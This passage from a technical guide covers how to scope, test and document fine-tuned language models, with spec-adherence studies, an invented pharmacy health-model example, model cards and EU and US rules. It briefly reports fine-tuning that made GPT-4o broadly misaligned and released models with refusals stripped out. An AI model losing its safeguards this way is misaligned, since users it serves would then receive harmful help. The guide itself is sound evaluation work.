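A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't rely on these documents for detail. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan points out that the original developer is unlikely to specify how a model should handle particular legal questions, for example. The fine-tuning company has more expertise and a stronger incentive to do so, and Chan suggests that it might publish its own "downstream spec".

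### What tests of these specifications found

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. With each company's own model as judge, Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad answers.

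One OpenAI rule aimed to prevent imminent harm but also called for a disclaimer and only generic advice. Judges therefore mistakenly marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. A rule that models should refuse briefly and without preaching did not cause this problem. Before training, a developer should try the criterion on a few obviously good answers and check that the judge accepts them.

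Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for problems in model specifications by generating over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and comparing twelve models' answers. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

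Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, judge models found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Some of these cases involved rules that contradicted each other. The three judge models agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the same rule differently. Developers could use such disagreement as an easy way to spot criteria that may need clearer wording.

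But disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a problem in the specification. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it may come from differences in training, and that a contradiction every model resolves the same way would go unnoticed. The researchers instead had a language model check the text of OpenAI's Model Spec. It extracted 405 rules and reported 13 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five of them.

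Two instructions to a model can conflict when a user asks for comments on some faulty code and wants only code in reply. The model should leave alone anything the user didn't ask it to change, but it should also produce code that runs. A scope statement can contain the same kind of conflict. Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks a health model for a daily spinach smoothie. Recipes should stay as they were before training, but spinach is rich in vitamin K, which can weaken the drug's effect. The developer needs to decide which instruction takes priority.

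OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short grading rubric. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. There is an average of fewer than three prompts per clause, so the results are weak evidence about any single rule. The prompts are also everyday requests, without attempts to trick the model.

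Their method for checking rubrics is worth copying. They wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether grading with the rubric produced the same labels. The samples should include hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in the spec's latest version have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases.

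### Example: a model for health answers

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant to answer health questions on a pharmacy's website. The scope statement and results below are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target criterion | The reference library supports every checkable claim, and the answer includes every warning on the question's checklist |
| Topics | Common conditions and non-prescription medicines, for adults |
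| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Task types | Questions and follow-ups, including ones with false premises |
| Conversation length | Up to eight user messages |
| Tools | Search of the reference library |
| Outside: children's doses | Give no dose and refer the user to a pharmacist |
| Outside: prescription medicines and rare diseases | Abstain |
| Outside: possible emergencies | Tell the user to call emergency services |
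| Outside: everything else | Same as the starting model |
| Must not change, with largest acceptable loss | Refusing harmful requests (2 points); answering harmless requests that sound dangerous (3 points); everyday tasks (3 points) |
| If instructions conflict | Safety warnings come first |

The next table shows how often each model did what the statement requires. A model passes only if the low end of its 95% interval reaches the pass mark, which makes passing by chance unlikely. In the last three rows, the interval and pass mark refer to the change from the starting model.

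| Position | Test | Prompts | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Low end of interval | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Questions in English | 600 | 71% | 90% | 87.6% | 85% |
| Inside | The same questions in Spanish | 600 | 68% | 88% | 85.4% | 85% |
| Inside | False premises | 300 | 74% | 90% | 86.6% | 85% |
| Inside | Eighth message of a conversation | 300 | 66% | 89% | 85.5% | 85% |
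| Near | Children's doses | 400 | 35% | 82% | 78.2% | 95% |
| Near | Prescription medicines and rare diseases | 400 | 40% | 97% | 95.3% | 95% |
| Near | Possible emergencies | 400 | 94% | 98% | 96.6% | 95% |
| Outside | Emails, recipes and other everyday tasks | 600 | 81% | 80.5% | −2.0 points | −3 points |
| Outside | Refusing harmful requests | 500 | 96% | 95.6% | −1.6 points | −2 points |
| Outside | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 500 | 92% | 91% | −2.9 points | −3 points |

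The model passes every test except the one on children's doses. When asked how much ibuprofen to give a six-year-old with a fever, it sometimes gives the adult dose. The company shouldn't release this version, because a wrong dose could seriously harm a child. Lowering the pass mark now would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

One remedy is a separate filter that recognises questions about children and replaces the answer with a referral to a pharmacist. Suppose it catches 90% of them. If its misses are independent of the model's mistakes, 10% × 18% = 1.8% of these questions will get a bad answer. If the model gets every missed question wrong, the figure will be 10%, and the test will still fail. The actual rate could well be closer to 10%, because a question like "How much ibuprofen for someone who weighs 20 kg?" contains few cues, for either the filter or the model, that it is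 about a child.

A safer choice is to narrow the scope by referring every question about doses to a pharmacist, whoever the patient is. Questions about doses should be easier to recognise than questions about children, but adults will lose some useful answers. The company could release that version once the model and filter together pass all ten tests on new prompts.

Meanwhile, it can train another version with examples of referring parents to a pharmacist. That version will also need the full set of tests.

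### Questions nobody planned for

Visitors to the pharmacy's website see a text box but not the scope statement. A notice could help, but the boundary may not make sense to them. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a task in which a model reads about a coin that someone flips several times and works out which side is up. Descriptions with more flips than the developer allowed for are outside the domain, and a user would have no reason to suspect that.

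Even the developer may not know exactly where a behaviour's scope should end. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on models trained for a single subject, raises the question of where the analysis of one kind of beam ends and general structural mechanics begins. It leaves a formal way to decide as an open engineering problem.

No list of tests can cover everything inside the boundary either. Combining 150 topics, two languages, five types of task and eight conversation lengths gives 12,000 combinations, even without varying the wording. The health example has 1,800 prompts to cover them all. Driving has the same problem, and Richard Hawkins notes that none of the published lists of driving conditions is guaranteed to be complete. He suggests starting with a rough description and adding detail where experience shows it matters.

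Detecting out-of-scope questions lets the developer act before the user reads a bad answer. A detector can be a classifier trained on examples, or it can measure the model's confidence or the question's distance from the training data. Distance is an unreliable measure of risk, though, because a question about a child's dose looks much like one about an adult's, even when the safe doses differ.

False alarms also add up, as they do with an LLM judge. If 1,000 of 10,000 questions are out of scope, a detector with the same error rates as the judge in the earlier example will miss 100 of them and stop 450 questions that the model should have answered. Detection is most worthwhile where a miss could cause serious harm and the subject is easy to recognise.

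The developer can send the questions the detector flags to the starting model. This preserves exactly the old behaviour on those questions, and with LoRA it can take little extra work, because the developer only has to switch off the added matrices. But it also loses any useful transfer. In the health example, sending questions about children's doses to the starting model would cut the success rate from 82% to 35%. Routing therefore suits poems and emails, where the aim is no change, and is a bad choice where the starting model was already unsafe. A switch in the middle of a conversation might also confuse users if the two models contradict each other.

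Monitoring after release can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Chan notes that tests can miss patterns such as extremely long conversations, which may weaken a model's safeguards. Chan recommends that developers publish how well their models follow the rules in real use and describe serious failures. For the health model, the company could review a random sample of conversations each week, add each new kind of failure to the tests, and decide in advance which failures would lead it to withdraw the model.

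The main objection to monitoring is that someone may suffer harm before the company notices the problem. Users may not report a false answer they believed, and reading their health questions raises privacy problems. An LLM judge can check more conversations than people can, but it also makes mistakes. Monitoring is still necessary for a product like this, though it can't justify releasing a model that failed a test on children's doses.

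### Which advice has experimental support

Experiments give good reason to test languages, task types and refusals separately, because training has changed them in different directions. They also support checking the wording of a criterion before using it, because judges misread or disagreed about the published rules. The CheckList user study supports planning tests by type, but it dates from 2020 and involved much simpler systems than today's assistants.

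The scope statement as a whole rests on engineering judgement and the comparison with cars and medical devices. No experiment seems to have compared products with and without one. The pass marks and acceptable losses in the health example are also judgements, and should depend on how much harm a failure could do.

The same goes for the choice between detection, routing and monitoring. We don't need an experiment to know that routing preserves the starting model's answers, because the weights are the same. But each developer will have to test how often a detector sends their own users' questions to the wrong model.

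## How to document the limits of a fine-tuned model

A scope statement helps people outside the company only if the developer publishes at least part of it. Developers usually do this in the model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its training, intended use, test results and limits. The original model card format has no entry for the model that a fine-tuned model was built from, and many developers also leave out the training data.

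### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card because people often discovered a model's errors only after its release. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Each card was to be one or two pages long and have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

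In the intended use section, the developer names the tasks and users the model is meant for and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues based the idea of listing out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". They advise developers to list the uses that people are likely to try by mistake and, where possible, to recommend a more suitable model. For a model trained to write accurate biographies, questions about medicines belong on this list, because they also call for factual prose and users may assume the model can answer them.

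The factors are conditions that might affect performance, such as who is in a photograph or what equipment took it. The developer reports results for each condition and for combinations of them. To explain why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination and lost. The court pointed out that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white and worked as secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in factories. Similarly, a language model might do well on Spanish prompts overall and on prompts with false premises overall, yet accept most false premises in Spanish.

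The two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describe a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Neither the samples nor the format deals with models adapted from another developer's work. The entry for the model's version covers differences from earlier versions, but the format has no field for the starting model, the claims on its card, or whether those claims are still true after fine-tuning. A developer could fill in every field without mentioning that the model refuses fewer harmful requests than it did before fine-tuning.

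### What published cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had model cards and 75.2% had "safety-specific fields".

The second figure is probably too high, and the true share of cards with useful safety information could be much lower than 75%. The paper describes only one count of safety content, a keyword search with categories from a US government framework for managing AI risks. A card counts as covering chemical, biological and nuclear dangers if it contains any word that starts with "capabilit". It counts as covering information security if it contains "capabilities" or "availability". The sentence "This model has strong coding capabilities" would count towards both categories, which were the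 two most common, with 256 and 288 models.

Chae and colleagues also complain that many safety statements are too vague to test. For example, "may generate harmful content" is true of almost any language model, before or after fine-tuning, whereas someone else can check "refused 176 of 200 harmful requests, compared with 190 for the starting model". Missing results are an old problem. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed about 32,000 model cards, found evaluation results in only 27% of the evaluation sections that developers had filled in.

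Han and Takahashi, who measured losses of safety and ability in public fine-tuned models, also examined what the makers of such models document. They collected 1,253 models tagged on Hugging Face as derived from Llama-3.2-1B. They kept the 521 whose model cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety, then had a small Llama model answer four yes/no questions about each card.

| What the card documents | Cards | Share of the 521 | Share of all 1,253 |
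|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 436 | 84% | 35% |
| Task | 422 | 81% | 34% |
| Training dataset | 148 | 28% | 12% |
| Safety aims or measures | 60 | 12% | 5% |
| All four | 24 | 5% | 2% |

The last column is a minimum, because some cards that failed the keyword search may also have contained this information. Cards for models derived from the larger Llama-3.1-8B were only slightly better. Of the 2,322 that passed the search, 35% named the dataset and 14% mentioned safety.

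Even among the 12% counted as having a safety note, the makers may not have tested anything. In the researchers' list of selected models, a card that announces the removal of refusals counts as having one. None of the four questions covered test results or comparisons with the starting model. The census also left out any model whose maker had not tagged its parent, and the cards for those models may well be worse.

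The missing datasets matter most for predicting side effects, because without them a reader can't tell which inputs are in-domain, look for accidental patterns in the data, or ask a strong model what the training might have changed.

### A card that records where a model came from

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for models whose weights anyone can download. Its main addition is a section on the model's heritage, where the developer names the base model and its exact version and lists any other models that wrote training examples or graded answers. The list is useful because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's style and patterns of refusal. An exact entry for the base model would also have settled which version the makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO started from.

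Another section covers the origin of the alignment training, meaning the stages that shaped how the model behaves. For each stage, the developer states whether the feedback came from people or an AI system. If it came from an AI system, the developer names the system and states how much of its feedback people checked.

The developer then reports whether they retested safety after modifying the model and compared the results with the base model's. For harmful requests, the developer records observed behaviour, such as "Refuses 95% of direct requests", along with the size of the test set, the judge and the date. The template also has space for known failures and anything the developer did not test.

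The card applies to one release only. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should update or replace the card and mark which sections are still valid. The parameter count, for example, usually stays the same after fine-tuning, but a refusal rate or a French translation score is out of date until someone measures it again. The new card may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word.

The template would clearly improve on most existing cards, but it makes benchmark results optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. Origins can suggest what to test, but they don't show how much a model has changed. For example, training on code barely affected refusals in one Qwen model but removed most of them in a small Llama model. A checkbox confirming that each model was retested wouldn't record that difference.

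The minimum retest they recommend, a spot check of the main safety scenarios, is also too weak. If refusals fall by seven percentage points, a check with 20 prompts will on average find only one or two fewer refusals, which could easily be due to chance. Because the template is about safety, general factuality appears only as a checkbox in the optional section.

A model card also can't prevent use outside the model's scope. Common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, give broad permission to use and modify a model, so a card's list of discouraged uses is only advice. An acceptable use policy can prohibit uses, but only 21% of the 500 models had one. Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce such a policy unless it is part of the licence.

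### Cards written by language models

Writing a good model card takes time, so a developer may want to have a language model do it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a system that writes a card from the files in a model's repository and any paper about the model. In a test on 48 models that already had detailed cards, 54% of the generated cards were completely correct. The others typically had an error in one section, usually speculation or a citation to a source that didn't support the statement. The generated text differed most from the original in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, where a reader would look for the model's limits.

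Fine-tuned models would probably be harder to document automatically. All 48 test models were popular base models, since Toma and colleagues excluded derived models to focus on original content. The associated paper was the most useful input, but small fine-tuned models often don't have one. Without it, a system might use the base model's paper and present its results as those of the fine-tuned model. A plausible invented entry is worse than a blank field because it hides that information is missing.

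The researchers' other tool is safer. It moves the text of an existing card into standard sections and writes "Not available" where the card has no information. It lost 4.5% of the separate pieces of information in the median card, and it misplaced content in only 1.9% of sections. A developer could use it to find the gaps and then fill them with real test results, which a language model can't supply if nobody ran the tests.

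### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become the provider of a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens.

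The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these duties limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks of the most advanced models). As a rough test, the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Almost no narrow fine-tuning comes close. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. When a developer fine-tunes all of a model's weights on example answers, the number of parameters cancels out:

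modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ fine-tuning tokens ÷ original training tokens

If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the developer would need to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. The insecure-code dataset that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned had 6,000 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is 6 million tokens, roughly 1/800,000 of the amount needed.

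A modifier who doesn't know how many operations it took to train the original model, and can't estimate the number, uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it does not. The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the ordinary one. For a model without systemic risk that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the ordinary threshold is 10²⁴ and the fixed one is 30 times lower.

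Those who cross the threshold need to document only the modification, including the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

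The European Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and says that its approach may change. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, which has begun. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

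A company that avoids these duties may still have others, because the Act separately regulates finished systems that use a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that repurposing a system for a high-risk area can bring new obligations. A company that fine-tunes a general chatbot for such a use should check the rules for the whole product as well as the model.

### Measuring change instead of compute

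The compute threshold is easy to apply, but compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change directly. One method is to estimate both models' levels on several broad abilities and add up the differences. The other is to compare their answers to the same multiple-choice questions, with a correction for chance:

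agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71. Complete agreement would give a score of 1.

The two methods can give different results, since a model can keep the same overall ability but get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare abilities because the law is about general-purpose models, though they accept that this would miss narrow changes. Neither method is well suited to emergent misalignment, which affects what a model tends to do more than what it can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that later work could add such tendencies to the comparison, and they leave open how large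 a change should make a model count as new.

A regulator would need to settle these questions before using either method, but a developer could put the agreement score on a model card now. The score is easy to calculate and shows how much the answers have changed, though not whether they have improved.

### Why US state laws miss most fine-tuners

State laws that target the largest developers have even less effect on fine-tuning. According to Chae and colleagues, the duties for large developers in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Few models are that large, and most people who fine-tune models have far less revenue.

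The law's requirements are also poorly suited to documenting side effects. Large developers have to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but a company could comply fully without disclosing that its factuality training had made a model more likely to accept false premises. For most fine-tuned models, then, a useful card depends on the developer choosing to write one.

### An entry for the biography model

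The example below documents the biography model. Its details are invented, and its success rates come from the earlier example on comparing two models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Example Assistant 2.1, with a link to the exact weights |
| Training | DPO on 10,000 pairs of the starting model's own biographies |
| Target criterion | Every checkable claim in a biography of a real person has support in a reliable source |
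| Training score | Share of claims that Wikipedia supports, according to an automatic checker; ignores length, relevance and coverage |
| Data range | English requests for biographies of 300 people with Wikipedia pages; no false premises |
| Tested inputs | New biographies, medical questions, false premises and harmful requests, all in English and in one message |
| Untested inputs | Other languages, long conversations, software tools, and people without a Wikipedia page |
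| Claims from the starting model's card | Still valid: number of parameters. Measured again: refusal rate. Not measured again: coding, maths and translation scores |
| Known failures | Often accepts false premises, such as that Mary Wollstonecraft wrote *Frankenstein*; refuses fewer harmful requests |
| Retest after | Further training, merging or compression; a new language, system prompt or tool; a serious failure of a new kind |

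The next table shows the changes from the starting model. "Newly right" is the number of prompts on which only the fine-tuned model succeeded, and "newly wrong" is the number on which only the starting model succeeded.

| Tested inputs | Prompts | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Newly right | Newly wrong | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New biographies | 400 | 60% | 80% | 100 | 20 | +20 (+15.0 to +25.0) |
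| Medical questions | 200 | 60% | 66% | 32 | 20 | +6 (−1.0 to +13.0) |
| False premises | 200 | 70% | 52% | 10 | 46 | −18 (−24.9 to −11.1) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 200 | 95% | 88% | 2 | 16 | −7 (−11.0 to −3.0) |

The counts of newly right and newly wrong answers take little space and let readers check the intervals, which they couldn't do from the two success rates alone. The interval for medical questions includes zero, so the developer shouldn't advertise better medical accuracy or report that the training had no effect on it.

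A full card would also give the average number of supported claims per biography and the share of requests the model declined, before and after training. It should name the judge and give the judge's error rates for both models.

Disclosing a failure on the model card doesn't make it acceptable. A fall in refusals of 3 to 11 points is a good reason to delay the release and fix the model. Worse handling of false premises might be tolerable in a product that only accepts a person's name and returns a biography, but not in an open chatbot.

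The documentation should list every change that can affect the model's answers as a reason to retest. Pacchiardi and colleagues include fine-tuning, removing information, pruning (deleting parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the weights with less numerical precision to save memory). A new file format or a different chip doesn't require a retest if the outputs are identical. New system prompts and tools don't change the weights, but they can change what users see, so the developer should test the finished product again.

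Other people may make some of these changes without telling the developer. Han and Takahashi counted 230 quantised versions of Llama-3.2-1B on Hugging Face. The developer can't test them all, which is a good reason to state on the model card that the results on it apply only to the released weights.

### Unread cards and false assurance

One objection to all this documentation is that nobody will read it. Chae and colleagues cite legal research which found that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices and nutrition labels, often fail to inform people. They reply that model cards are for developers, who have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. That is true, but developers who can understand a card may still not take the time to read it.

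Download data do little to show whether documenting a model's limits attracts users. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face. The median model card had 451 words among the top 10% of models by downloads and 234 among the bottom 80%. Developers may prefer well-documented models, but well-known companies may also write longer cards and attract more downloads for other reasons. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and links, which help people run a model but don't show where it fails. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords.

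A card may go unread, which is a reason to keep it short. The safety card has dozens of checkboxes, although its creators warn against overloading readers. Someone choosing a model mainly needs to know what got worse and what nobody tested, so those entries belong at the top, with the details in a linked document. If the main entries were also stored in a form that software can read, a program could warn a company building a product in Spanish that the developer tested the model only in English.

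Even a model card that people read can make the model look better than it is, because developers choose their own tests and have an incentive to report the flattering ones. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host models. These would help, but there are too many fine-tuned models to audit them all. Publishing the test prompts and the models' answers is an easier protection, and it lets sceptical readers repeat part of the work. The developer should keep some prompts private so that later models can't be trained on the whole test.

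Even an honest card can mislead readers who take a list of passed tests as proof that the model is safe. Uncertainty intervals and a prominent list of untested inputs reduce this risk, though probably not by much for a reader in a hurry. The card is still worth having, partly because a developer has to compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model to fill it in properly. That comparison can reveal a serious loss before release, even if nobody outside the company reads the card.
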